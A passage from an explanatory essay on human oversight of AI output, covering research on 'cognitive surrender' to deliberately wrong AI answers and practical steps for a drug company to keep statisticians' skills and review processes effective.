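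People's confidence does not fall with their ability. The Reuters Institute describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which 1,372 participants adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and still became more confident. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, thinks he sees something similar among young journalists, who want to use AI to get things done quickly.

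The remedy is to keep doing some of the work without AI. The drug company's second statistician already does this when she recomputes 20 tables from the trial plan, so those 120 hours give her practice as well as a check on the results. The company should rotate the task among its junior statisticians, or only one person will keep the skill. The doctor could write one article in ten herself. The company can tell whether this is enough by comparing how many planted errors people find each quarter.

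Reviewers also need a reason to stay in the job. The experts in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted a clear task, some insight into how the AI reached its answers, a meaningful part in the result and contact with other reviewers. A statistician gets little of this from confirming tables all year, but gets most of it from helping to write the trial plan, recomputing the key results and discussing the differences with a colleague. The company loses little by arranging the work this way.

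When a reviewer catches a serious mistake, the company has to look for the same mistake elsewhere. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the law firm that had only a general policy had also received a warning that should have made it review its procedures. The 14 missing patients are such a warning for the drug company. If its statisticians used the same AI program in the last three trials, they should recompute the side-effect tables for all three, at six hours a table, before anyone relies on those results again.
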